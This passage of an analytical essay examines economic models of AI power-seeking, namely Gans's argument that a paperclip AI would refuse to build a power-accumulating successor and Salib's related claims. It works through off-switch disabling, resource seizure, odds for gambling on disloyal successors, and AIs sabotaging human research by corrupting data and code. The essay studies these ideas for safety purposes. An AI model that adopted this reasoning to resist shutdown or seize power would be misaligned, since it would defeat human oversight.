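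The model also assumes that seizure destroys nothing. If only 60 per cent of what the AI took survived the struggle, its incentives would be the same as with p = 0.6, so this assumption also overstates how much power the AI would seek. But it understates how much people lose for each unit the AI gains. In the equal society, the AI would still stop at a strength of 0.5, but people would lose 50 units while the AI received only 30.

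Like Gans's model of research, this one understates the AI's incentive to invest, because the AI benefits from its power only once. If people in the equal society produced another 100 units the following year and the AI's power lasted, extra power would bring in 200 units per unit of strength over the two years. It would cost at most 120, so the AI would take everything. This omission could outweigh the others if power lasted for many years and people kept producing things for the AI to take.

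Finally, c(y) includes only the resources the AI spends. If the AI had to build a second AI to gain power for it, c(y) would not include the risk of losing control of that second AI.

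## Why an AI might refuse to create a more powerful AI

In the model of costly power, the paperclip AI becomes stronger just by spending resources. Gans thinks the AI would more likely have to build a second AI to gain power on its behalf, and that this second AI would endanger the first for the same reasons that the first endangers people. He concludes that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would choose to stay weak, which he calls self-regulation.

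Gans announced the idea on Digitopoly in November 2017 as a preliminary argument that had not been peer reviewed. In February 2018 it became a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economists' drafts without refereeing them. It was published in *AI & Society* (volume 41, issue 4) in 2026. In the 2018 paper, Gans defines a control problem, makes two assumptions about how AIs improve, and derives the result from them.

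### Three conditions for a control problem

Suppose that an initial agent, human or AI, has strength s and can switch on another AI with strength s_A. According to Gans, the initial agent has a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The two have different interests. In symbols, π_A(x) ≠ π_s(x), where x is the allocation of resources among all agents.
2. The AI wants more than the initial agent can protect. Its ideal amount of resources is greater than ∫₀^s f(s) ds, the total held by everyone no stronger than the initial agent.
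3. The AI is stronger, so s_A > s.

If all three hold, Gans argues, the initial agent loses everything it has by switching on the AI.

In the equal society from before, people hold 100 units between them. If an owner is stronger than 30 per cent of people, everyone up to the owner's level holds 30 units in total. An AI with a strength of 0.5 that wants all the metal it can get meets all three conditions. If its strength were only 0.2, the owner could take back whatever it took. If it wanted exactly what the owner wants, the owner would not mind it holding everything.

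The second condition is harder to interpret. Suppose the AI wants only 20 units. If it gains strength gradually and robs the weakest people first, it will have its 20 units before it reaches the owner, who loses nothing. But an AI that is already strong could take its 20 units from anyone, including the owner. The condition therefore fits an AI that gains strength gradually better than one that is strong from the start.

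The first condition depends on what the two agents want, not on whether they are separate. Gans compares self-improvement to creative destruction, the economists' term for new products and firms replacing old ones. A paperclip AI would accept its own replacement by a better paperclip AI because it wants paperclips, no matter who makes them. It has a reason to worry only if its successor wants something else.

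### The off-switch game

The owner might try to solve the control problem with an off-switch, but a paperclip maximiser would try to disable it. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful result. As Gans describes their model, the AI has the same interests as the human and understands that the human sometimes knows things it does not. If the human reaches for the switch, the AI is probably about to do something neither of them wants, so it leaves the switch alone.

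A hypothetical example shows why the AI's interests matter. Suppose that an AI has a plan with a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20, and that only the owner can tell which it will be. If the AI goes ahead regardless, the owner gains 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the owner can switch the AI off in the bad case, the average gain is 7. An AI that wants what the owner wants is therefore better off by 6 if it lets the owner switch it off.

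Now suppose the AI wants only paperclips and the plan makes 10 of them in either case. The switch reduces the expected number from 10 to 7, so the AI disables it if it would lose fewer than three paperclips by doing so.

Gans says the off-switch game contains no control problem because its two players have no conflict of interest. He is right, but the game still matters to anyone who thinks people could build an AI with interests close enough to their own.

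An AI with an off-switch for its successor would be in the same position as the owner. On Digitopoly, Gans imagines a paperclip AI that builds a "Terminator" AI to seize resources and holds its off-switch. The Terminator might be more intelligent than the paperclip AI and see it as a threat.

### Why gaining power would take a second AI

Gans makes two assumptions, which he labels A1 and A2:

- **A1:** An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with specific goals.
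- **A2:** An AI needs power-accumulation capabilities to increase its power.

The second seems to imply almost nothing on its own. Together with A1, it means that an AI that wants more power must switch on another AI that specialises in gaining it, which Gans calls a power-accumulation AI.

The background to A1 is an argument from the 1960s by the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Gans says an economist would expect the AI to do this by dividing up the work, and he traces the idea of specialisation in mental work to Charles Babbage in 1832. For example, a paperclip AI might build a research AI to turn wood products into metal, and a power-accumulating AI to attack buildings and pull them down for their metal.

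This reasoning supports a weaker claim than A1, which states that an AI cannot improve without specialists. It gives a reason to expect only that specialists would gain power faster or with fewer resources. Gans openly describes specialisation as the superior path and then assumes that it is the only one.

How a society divides its resources can change whether the AI seeks power by itself. Suppose that a specialist can reach strength s for 60s² units, as before, and that the paperclip AI can do it alone for twice as much, 120s². In the equal society, the AI would still raise its own strength to about 0.42. It would take 42 units, spend 21 of them on power and have 21 left for paperclips, without creating anything that could threaten it. In the unequal society, where stronger people hold more, the AI would spend more on power than it gained at every level, so it would stay weak. An AI may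 therefore seek power by itself even when specialists have a large advantage.

Gans also assumes that research and power are separate, but they may not be. An AI that studies how to break down wood and stone might discover a good explosive. A paperclip AI that became very good at selling paperclips would also gain some power of persuasion without creating a specialist AI.

### The proof, step by step

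According to Proposition 3, under A1 and A2, no AI will switch on a power-accumulation AI unless it is itself a power-accumulation AI. To follow the proof, suppose a paperclip AI in the unequal society has earned 10 units by trade. People hold another 100 units, and a specialist can overtake all of them using 60 units.

The proof starts from the assumption that the paperclip AI has zero strength, like every AI that does not specialise in power. By A1 and A2, it can gain strength only by switching on a power-accumulation AI.

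Next, Gans assumes that the power-accumulation AI's only goal is to get as much power as it can, so it spends everything it has on power. After overtaking everyone, it would have 40 units left. A paperclip maximiser would use these to make paperclips, but the power-accumulation AI spends them on more power.

The successor is also stronger than the paperclip AI as soon as it has any power. It can take the paperclip AI's 10 units, and the paperclip AI cannot take anything back. Gans considers a rule that forces the successor to hand over any resources it does not use to gain power. The rule makes no difference, because the successor uses all its resources to gain power.

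The paperclip AI therefore makes no paperclips if it switches on the successor and 10 if it does not, so it leaves the successor off. The same comparison applies to any other AI that has no power of its own and a goal that needs resources.

This last step works only if the AI has something to lose. Gans's AI starts with no resources. If it expected never to get any, it would make no paperclips whether or not it created a more powerful AI, so it would have no reason to refuse. To have a reason, it needs an income from trade or a budget from its owner.

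The proof also treats the loss of control as certain. On Digitopoly, Gans wrote that the paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before switching on the successor. But an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips does not need certainty. If it kept control, it would have its own 10 units and the 40 left over from the seizure, for a total of 50. If it lost control, it would have nothing. It should therefore switch on the successor if its chance of keeping control is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. If it earned only 1 unit by trade, a chance above 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent, would be enough.

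Gans argues in his essay that creating a stronger AI would seem too risky even to an AI that wanted power to protect itself from people. But an AI that expects people to shut it down soon anyway has little to lose, so an AI with poor prospects is the most likely to take the risk.

Proposition 3 holds even without the conditions of Proposition 2, under which an AI that uses resources to gain power takes everything. This is because a paperclip AI with no power loses its resources to any successor with a little power, even one that never overtakes the strongest people. Gans extends the result to an initial agent that already has some power. He uses the conditions of Proposition 2 for this extension, because a successor that takes everything must also take what the initial agent holds.

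The paper could have used a weaker condition here. Proposition 2 is about an AI that stops when more power is no longer worth the resources it takes, but an AI that wants power for its own sake stops only when it runs out of resources. In the equal society, a paperclip maximiser would keep 42 units for paperclips, but a power-accumulation AI would use them to overtake everyone else. An initial agent would be safe only if it were already too strong for its successor to overtake, even with all the resources the successor could collect.

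### Why research is different

A paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI. The research AI has a different goal and might want all available resources, but it has no power to take them, so the third condition fails. The paperclip AI can decide how many resources to give it.

Suppose that the paperclip AI gives 2 of its 10 units to a research AI, which finds a way to make one and a half paperclips from each unit. The paperclip AI then makes 12 paperclips from the remaining 8 units. The research AI might have preferred to use all 10 units, but it could not force the paperclip AI to hand over the rest.

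The paperclip AI also has to consider what the research AI might build. If the research AI switched on a power-accumulation AI to get more resources, the paperclip AI and the research AI would both lose everything. Proposition 3 covers this case, because the research AI would be in the same position as the paperclip AI. It would lose its 2 units and could do no more research, so it also refuses to switch on a power-accumulation AI. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI can be sure of controlling the research AI.

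This conclusion holds only if the research AI understands the control problem. Gans defines a superintelligent AI as one that understands how to improve itself and all the implications of doing so. But under A1, the AI improves itself by employing specialists, and a specialist that is very good at chemistry might lack this understanding. The paperclip AI might then have to choose between a narrow research AI that could make a mistake and a broader one that is harder to predict.

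### A world of powerless AIs

If every AI reasons this way, all of them remain powerless and get what they need by voluntary trade. A person can then safely switch on a paperclip AI, because it will not create anything people cannot control. Gans goes further and claims that the existence of a paperclip AI cannot make people worse off.

He is right about the people who trade with the AI, since they can refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. But trade can also hurt people who take no part in it. Suppose a paperclip AI buys so much steel that the price rises from 10 to 15. A bicycle maker who would have paid up to 12 now goes without, although nobody stole from her. The trades don't compensate her, though a government could do so by taxing the steel sellers, who gain from the higher price.

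Peaceful trade also requires people to respect the AIs' property. In a jungle, anyone could take the steel that a powerless AI had bought. Gans suggests that property rules could therefore be self-enforcing, since an AI might gain more from their protection than from getting round them. His argument seems to apply better to a law that lets AIs own some things than to one that bars them from owning anything, since AIs under a total ban would have no property to protect.

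Gans writes in his essay that one old-fashioned danger remains, which is that a person builds an AI whose goal is to acquire power, and it succeeds. Proposition 3 does not apply, because the first AI is already a power-accumulation AI. The person who switches it on has the same control problem as a paperclip AI would, and should refuse for the same reason. But a person may not understand the problem, as a superintelligent AI would by definition. Someone might overestimate their control over the AI, or expect it to rob only their enemies.

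### Giving the successor a better goal

In the proof, the power-accumulation AI wants power for itself. But the paperclip AI would set its successor's goal and could choose a more useful one, such as gaining power and handing over the resources. If the successor did as intended, the paperclip AI would have solved its control problem, and Proposition 2 would again describe the outcome.

Gans raises this objection himself. He connects it with contractibility, the economists' term for whether people can specify a reward precisely enough to write it into a contract. A superintelligent AI might specify rewards more precisely than people can, and a paperclip maximiser has the further advantage of a simple goal.

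His reply resembles Bostrom's argument about the AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Once the successor has gained enough power and handed over the resources, or the technology for taking them, it has no further purpose and should switch itself off. But it cannot be certain that its job is finished, and it could not switch itself back on. It therefore stays on if it thinks the paperclip AI might need it again. If it thinks it might need more power, it keeps accumulating it, using resources that the paperclip AI would rather turn into paperclips. The successor's interests then differ from those of the paperclip AI, which is now the weaker of the two.

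The difficulty might disappear if the successor completely trusted the AI that created it, because the successor could ask whether it had finished. Gans makes this point about an AI that lets a human judge its work, but adds that the difficulty might return if the AI were more powerful than the human and did not trust the human perfectly.

The reply works best if the successor has a goal it can complete. If its goal is to deliver 40 units and stop, it gives up nothing it wants by using any further resources to gain power. But if its goal is to deliver as many units as possible, every unit it spends on unnecessary power is a unit it fails to deliver, so a small chance of needing more power is not a good enough reason to keep accumulating it.

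A conflict of interest may also be too small to deter an AI from creating a successor. If the successor kept 5 of the 40 units in reserve and delivered 35, the paperclip AI would have 45 units instead of the 10 it could earn by trade. Gans's reply gives a reason to expect some conflict between the two AIs, but to deter the paperclip AI in this example, the successor would have to keep all 40 units or take some of the paperclip AI's own.

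### An AI that keeps its goal as it improves

The other objection is that the AI might not need a successor, because it could become more powerful by changing itself. Gans asks whether the AI would still be the same agent afterwards, and whether it could commit its later self to its original goal. If it could not, its improved self would be a stronger agent with different interests, and the AI would face the same control problem as with a separate AI.

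Gans calls the assumption of separate AIs fundamental to his result. If a single integrated AI could learn, gain power and still hold itself to its original goal, Proposition 3 would not apply, and under the conditions of Proposition 2 the AI would take everything. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible, and he urges AI researchers and philosophers to concentrate on this question. He describes his result as a set of conditions that may give some assurance if they are true.

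On Digitopoly, he adds that an AI might change its goal by accident, without noticing. A cautious AI would take this into account, but here too it would not need to be certain of keeping its goal. In the example with 10 units from trade and 40 from seizure, an AI that could gain power as easily as a specialist would go ahead if it thought its goal had more than a 20 per cent chance of surviving the change.

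## Whether an AI could control the AIs it creates

Gans's paperclip AI refuses to switch on an AI that specialises in gaining power, because it expects to lose control of that AI. The law professor Peter Salib reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2023), where he argues that an improved AI would threaten the AI it came from for the same reasons that a very capable AI would threaten people. In a later version with the same title, Salib (2024) criticises as too strong Gans's assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrow specialists in power and that it cannot make those specialists share its interests.

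Salib argues that three common reasons for worrying about AI apply whether the builder is a person or an AI. One is instrumental convergence. The others are that a capable system can have any goal, good or bad, and that alignment, or getting an AI to want what its builder wants, is hard. In his example, a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the steel AI begins dismantling the hardware its builder runs on.

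Salib's argument covers more cases than Gans's. Gans's paperclip AI would employ a research AI, because a research AI has no power over it. Salib's AI would hesitate to create any successor more capable than itself. The difference matters only if general ability brings power. An AI that is better only at chemistry may be easy to contain, but one that is better at everything is also better at persuasion and at breaking into computers. Salib writes about general improvement, which is the case that worries most people. But he can't assume, as Gans does, that an AI would fail to align its successor, so he has to show that alignment would be hard for an AI too.

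### Passing on a simple goal

A paperclip AI seems to have an advantage over people in controlling the AIs it creates, because its programmers wrote down its simple goal and it could copy that goal into its successor.

Salib replies that a successor given a copy of the original's goal might become its rival. If the goal is "maximise the paperclips that I make", the successor will try to maximise the paperclips that it makes, and will compete with the original for metal. Salib acknowledges in a note that the conflict disappears if the goal counts every paperclip, regardless of who made it. He thinks the self-regarding version is more likely, because training has to reward an AI for its own actions. An AI rewarded whenever anybody made a paperclip would learn little from the reward.

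The AI may also learn a different goal from the one its programmers specified. They train it with a formula that scores its behaviour, and it may pick up another goal that happened to go with high scores. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key always helped. When the researchers moved the AI to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

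Salib expects capable systems to misgeneralise by default. Many goals besides the intended one earn high scores in training, so an AI will probably hit on one of those first, and a concrete goal such as finding metal is easier to plan around than an abstract one. An AI trained to make paperclips might therefore come to value bending metal into clips. If it trained a successor with the same scoring formula, the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would regard it as a failure. To pass on its real goal, the original would first have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its network, which people do not know how to do reliably either.

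This is a good answer for AIs that learn their goals in training, as current ones do. It works less well for the paperclip maximiser in Gans's model, which by assumption has a simple goal and knows what it is. If someone built an AI like that, it would probably have the least trouble passing on its goal. A successor's goals might also overlap with the original AI's enough to satisfy the original. Suppose the original could bend 10 units of metal by itself, while a successor would seize 100 units, cast 80 and bend 20. Creating the successor would double the amount of bent metal, even though the successor mostly wants something else.

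A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay addressed partly to future AI systems, gives another reason to think that AIs could control the AIs they create more easily than humans can. The methods that produced an AI also produced its goals, so using them again with small changes would probably produce an AI with similar goals. People have no comparable method for giving an AI human goals. But Salib points out that the purpose of building a better AI is for it to find strategies the old one lacked, and its goals are likely to shift when it does.

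### Self-modification, copies and faster hardware

Gans left open whether a self-improving AI could keep its original goal. Salib argues that retraining on new data could change the AI's goals, so it would carry the same risk as building a successor.

A reader of the version Salib posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety, suggested that an AI could change itself gradually, check the result each time and restore a backup if its goals had changed. Salib answered that the changed AI would not want to go back, because it would judge the change by its new goals. He is right about an AI that checks itself, but the AI could instead leave an unchanged copy in charge to test each new version before handing over any resources. The copy would have an ordinary control problem, though a milder one than Gans describes, because the new version would be only slightly more capable. A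 new version with different goals would still have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

Some AIs might also welcome a change of goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, correcting whatever they regard as flaws. A trained system may have conflicting drives and prefer to be rid of one. For example, an AI with something like curiosity might replace it with a calculation of what information is worth. An AI that wants its goals to change in some respects has less reason to fear retraining than a pure paperclip maximiser does.

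An AI that does not want to risk any change could make exact copies of itself. Salib again answers that self-regarding goals would turn the copies into competitors. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often do things that none of their members want. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study by the AI developer Anthropic, provides some evidence of this for AIs. It found that teams of AI agents with a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. But a firm gave these agents their common goal, so the result is weak evidence about whether copies with goals of their own would cooperate.

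Readers also proposed limits that would make copying safer for the AI. It could delete each copy after a short time or when the copy had finished its task, and forbid copies from making further copies. These limits would only need to hold long enough for the AI to research a better solution.

Faster hardware seems safer still, because the AI could run the same program. Salib concedes that the risk is relatively low, but he thinks the improvement is limited. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. Running much faster could also change how an AI behaves and what it cares about, since it would face different opportunities and find the slow outside world awkward to deal with. This may be true of very large increases in speed, but an AI seems to have little reason to worry about a machine that is twice as fast.

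When readers pressed him on this, Salib suggested defining self-improvement as improvements that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in an AI's goals. He thinks safer improvements are less likely to transform what an AI can do. This definition makes his conclusion easier to defend but less useful. If self-improvement is risky by definition, it is not surprising that an AI would avoid it, and we still need to know how powerful an AI could become through copies, hardware and better tools alone.

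### How loyal a successor has to be

Salib concludes that an AI that could not align its successor should not create one. But the paperclip AI in the earlier example could get 10 units from trade or 50 through a successor. It needed only a chance above 20 per cent of keeping control for creating the successor to be worthwhile. The formula below generalises that example and comes from neither Salib nor Gans. The example's numbers are invented.

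Let v be what the AI can expect without a successor, V what it would get through a loyal successor, and q the probability that the successor is loyal. If a disloyal successor leaves it with nothing, the AI gains on average by creating one when

qV > v, or equivalently q > v/V.

With v = 10 and V = 100, the AI creates a successor if the chance that the successor will be loyal is above 10 per cent. An AI that put the chance of betrayal at eight in nine would still go ahead. Alignment could therefore be very hard for AIs, as Salib argues, but not hard enough to stop them from creating successors.

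The threshold is this low partly because the AI values every unit equally. A risk-averse AI values each further unit less than the one before, so it gives more weight to keeping what it has. For example, if its utility from x units is √x, the safe option is worth √10, or about 3.2, and a loyal successor is worth √100, or 10, so the chance of loyalty must be above about 32 per cent. The next table adds an AI whose utility is x/(x + 10), which never reaches 1 however large x is.

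| Utility from x units | Loyalty needed if V = 100 | If V = 10,000 | If V = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| √x | 32% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| x/(x + 10) | 55% | 50% | 50% |

A mildly risk-averse AI needs a better chance of success before it gambles, but a large enough prize still makes the gamble worthwhile. The AI in the last row never accepts a chance below one half, because with 10 units it already has half of all the utility it could get. People would therefore be safer with AIs whose utility has a ceiling, but they would have to build in that ceiling themselves, and training doesn't reliably give an AI the goal that people intend.

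The AI's safe option may also be worth less than it looks. Salib notes that people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, and he thinks this gives AIs another reason to obstruct human progress. But it also gives an AI a reason to build a successor before people do. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the firm replaces the AI with a model that has other goals. The 10 units the AI could earn are then worth only 2 on average, so a risk-neutral AI would accept a successor with a 3 per cent chance of being loyal.

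The AI might improve its odds by taking small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay about whether AIs could take over alignment research from people, suggests that the first AIs to do so might build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust. An AI with goals that people dislike could use the same method. If each of ten generations passes on the original goal with a probability of 0.95, the tenth has a 60 per cent chance of still having it. With a probability of 0.8, the chance is just under 11 per cent, which is still enough when V is ten times v.

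However, an AI that grows in steps has more to lose each time. If an early successor has raised its holdings from 10 units to 50, a risk-neutral AI needs a more than 50 per cent chance that the next successor will be loyal before it will gamble them to get 100. The risk of a disloyal successor might therefore stop an AI's growth only after it had become quite powerful.

### How well AIs align other AIs now

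The value of q depends on how good AIs are at aligning other AIs, and some recent experiments bear on this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether language models could help to align themselves. The models worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles the problem an AI would face with a stronger successor. According to Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in seven days.

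The gap is the difference between the weak model's score and the score the strong model could reach with ideal training. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one could reach 80, a recovery of 97 per cent would mean a score of 79.4, and a recovery of 23 per cent a score of 64.6. The recovery percentage measures how much of the strong model's ability the weak model's supervision brought out. A successor could score very well on such a test and still be disloyal, because a disloyal AI also needs ability.

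*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) comes closer to testing alignment itself. In this study, AI agents proposed training methods and data to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents had to improve scores on several safety tests at once without greatly reducing the models' general ability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer audited conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

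For deception, the agents worked on a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run and closed, on average across several runs, 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules proposed methods that closed 20 per cent on average. If the model had started at 40 out of 100, Claude would have raised its score to 91 and the researchers to 52. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

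These results count against Salib's claim that alignment would be roughly as hard for AIs as for people. AIs seem to be better than people at alignment when researchers can already measure the failures. But an AI worried about its successor needs to know what the successor will do once nobody can stop it, and no public test measures that. The AI also could not make 150 attempts, because it might not get another chance after the first failure. And a model 4.7 times larger need not be much more capable, let alone capable enough to overpower its trainer.

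Salib thinks it would be excellent news if alignment turned out to be easy, because people could then align AIs too. This seems right if people learn how to do it first. But an AI with a bad goal could use the same methods to pass that goal on, and better methods would remove its main reason for restraint. In both studies, people chose the problem and how to score it, so the results are evidence of how skilled Claude is at this work. They provide almost no evidence about whether it would use that skill for a goal of its own.

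### Whether an AI would see the danger in time

Salib considers every order in which an AI could gain the abilities to recognise the danger of creating a successor, to build one, and to make one safe. The AI refuses to create a successor only if it gains the first ability before the other two.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
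| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The ratings for the two orders that end with "improve" are hard to reconcile. In both, the AI can align its successor by the time it can build one, so it has no reason to pause, yet Salib rates one low and the other high. This does not affect his main argument, because he expects AIs to recognise the danger first, then learn to improve themselves, and learn alignment last. Most people can follow the case for worrying about AI, while only a few can build a better AI and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that can improve itself on purpose must also understand that it has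 goals and that a better system might pursue different ones, which is most of what it needs to recognise the danger. Since a safe improved AI is only one of many possible improved AIs, he thinks a researcher will probably find unsafe ones first.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way". Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the most advanced models were already helping to develop their successors. This doesn't refute his prediction, because firms make the decisions and the models do the work they are given. He also excludes narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that have no conception of their own goals, although he considers them a serious danger. But because his prediction depends on AIs having their way, it is of little use for forecasting the next few years if people go on directing the research.

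An AI can also understand an argument without acting on it. Salib reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 could explain the risks of AI and how they apply to AIs that build other AIs. A model can do this because it was trained on many such explanations. It would refuse to help build other AIs only if it had goals to protect and gave weight to the danger to them.

*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that a model that helps build a better one is only building its own replacement. It concedes that a firm could keep trying until a model complied, or punish refusal. We therefore cannot tell from a model's willingness to help whether it has nothing of its own to protect or has learned in training not to refuse.

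Asking language models doesn't settle the matter. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* describes asking ChatGPT the question in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT answered that it would like a better memory of past conversations and a more nuanced understanding of emotion. The page rejects this answer as evidence because language models will also say they are hungry.

In some tabletop exercises, where participants play out how AI might develop, the AIs have refused to work on making AI more capable. A commenter on the essay reports one exercise in which all the AIs had goals contrary to people's and declined to improve themselves because they did not think they could control the result. In another game, the American AI would not do further work on capabilities until people it trusted were in power, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. These games suggest that Salib's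 reasoning comes naturally to someone thinking from an AI's point of view. They are weak evidence about what an AI would do, and in the second game the AI was using its refusal as a bargaining tool.

### When one exception is enough

Even if most AIs decide against creating a more powerful successor, people are safe only if none of the others creates one. If each of 100 AIs independently refrains with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all refrain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 0.999.

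The exception is likely to be an AI that overestimates its chances. Suppose the true chance that a successor will be loyal is 5 per cent for every AI, but one AI in a hundred estimates it at 15 per cent. With v = 10 and V = 100, that AI goes ahead because it expects 15 units, but it receives 5 on average. Firms might encourage this mistake. A commenter on the essay points out that AIs doing research are under pressure to believe whatever makes them productive, for example that their present methods will probably work on their successors.

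An AI that doubts the others also has less reason to hold back, because another AI's successor may take everything, including the 10 units it hoped to keep. If an AI knows that each of the other 99 will refrain with a probability of 0.99, the chance that they all do is again about 37 per cent, so its safe option is worth only 3.7 units. If it could protect itself by building a loyal successor first, it would accept any chance of loyalty above 3.7 per cent. An AI that puts that chance at 5 per cent would therefore refrain if it trusted the others and build a successor if it did not.

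Salib suggests in a note that AI development may have this structure, called a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, so each stays if he expects the others to stay and otherwise goes after a hare. Both outcomes are equilibria, and everyone prefers the stag. The hunters need to trust one another, and Salib thinks that AIs might manage this more easily than people. They could show one another their code, although this helps only if they can understand it. An AI could also predict what an exact copy of itself will do. There would be very few such AIs at first, perhaps only one.

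If all 100 AIs were copies of one model and always decided alike, the chance that all of them refrain would be 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if they decided independently. But in the other 1 per cent of cases, all 100 would create a successor at once. If the copies worked in different firms, with different instructions and information, the chance that all refrain would probably be between 37 and 99 per cent.

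Commenters on the essay disagree about whether AIs would race as people do. One expects each AI to reason that another company's AI will go ahead anyway. Another replies that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that this uncertainty should shrink as AIs become better at thinking. A third doubts that a race would force an AI to take large risks, because a lead of a few months might let it stay ahead using only the improvements it considered safe.

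People could also keep building new AIs, which would make agreement among the existing ones harder to maintain. Salib suggests that the existing AIs might stop people from doing this by corrupting researchers' data, adding errors to their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results that led nowhere. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. But AIs that could shut down research worldwide would have a great deal of power, whereas the AIs in Gans's peaceful world are safe to have around because they have no power over anyone.

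## When both sides can arm

In Gans's model of costly power, people do nothing while an AI arms against them. Economists who study conflict usually let both sides arm, in what they call the "guns versus butter" model. Each side divides its resources between production, which increases the total available to consume, and arms, which increase its own share of that total. The sides in these models are individuals, tribes or countries, so applying the results to an AI relies on analogy.

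*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets out the standard version. Side 1 has R₁ units of resources, puts g₁ of them into arms and uses the rest for production. Side 2 does the same with R₂ and g₂. Everything they produce goes into one pool, and their arms determine how they divide it. There is no court or police force, so neither side can rely on the other's promise to disarm.

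### How arms determine the shares

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's arms into its share of the pool. In the most common one, side 1's share is

g₁^m / (g₁^m + g₂^m)

and side 2 gets the rest. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly an advantage in arms raises the share won. If one side has 20 units of arms and the other has 10, the first gets two thirds of the pool when m = 1, four fifths when m = 2 and eight ninths when m = 3. We can also read the formula as each side's chance of winning the whole pool. The two readings give the same results if neither side minds risk.

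Military technology affects m. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest success function from data on conflict, so the values of m used here are only illustrative.

### Two equal sides

Suppose that both sides have R units and that m = 1. If side 1 adds a unit of arms, the pool shrinks by one unit, and side 1 bears its share of that loss. In return, its share rises by g₂/(g₁ + g₂)². Since the sides are identical, both spend the same amount g in equilibrium. The pool is then 2(R − g), each share is one half, and an extra unit of arms raises the share by 1/(4g). Neither side wants to change its spending when the gain equals the loss:

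2(R − g) / (4g) = 1/2, so g = R/2.

Each side therefore spends half of its resources on arms and ends up with R/2, half of what it would have in peace. If each side has 100 units, both spend 50 on arms, which leaves a pool of 100, and each gets 50. If one side cut its arms to 40, the pool would grow to 110, but its share would fall to four ninths and it would get about 49.

Both sides would be better off if neither armed, but then either could take the whole pool with a single unit of arms. In the lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, two countries dispute a resource, and zero war effort is likewise not self-enforcing even if both prefer it.

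For other values of m, each side spends mR/(m + 1) on arms and ends up with R/(m + 1). If m rises to 3, they spend three quarters of their resources on arms and each gets 25 units out of 100. Neither gains an advantage from the more decisive weapons, because both respond in the same way.

Adding rivals also increases waste. If n equal sides divide the pool in proportion to their arms, each spends (n − 1)/n of its resources on arms. Each of ten sides with 100 units would spend 90 and get 10. A world of many AIs armed against one another could therefore be much poorer than a world with two.

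### The paradox of power

A much poorer side can still take a sizeable share of the pool. Suppose the rich side has 100 units, the poor side has 10, and m = 1. The poor side gets about 30% of the pool. It spends all 10 units on arms because the last unit of arms brings in about 1.6 units from the pool, whereas a unit of production would add one unit to the pool, of which it would get only 0.3.

The rich side then chooses g to maximise (100 − g) × g/(g + 10), which gives g = √1,100 − 10, or about 23. It could put all 100 units into arms, ten times as many as the poor side, but that would leave nothing in the pool to divide. The next table includes some higher values of m. The poor side spends all 10 units on arms in every row.

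| Decisiveness (m) | Rich side's arms | Rich side's income | Poor side's income | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2 | 53.7 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 64.8 | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 71.3 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 77.9 | 3.7 | 21 |

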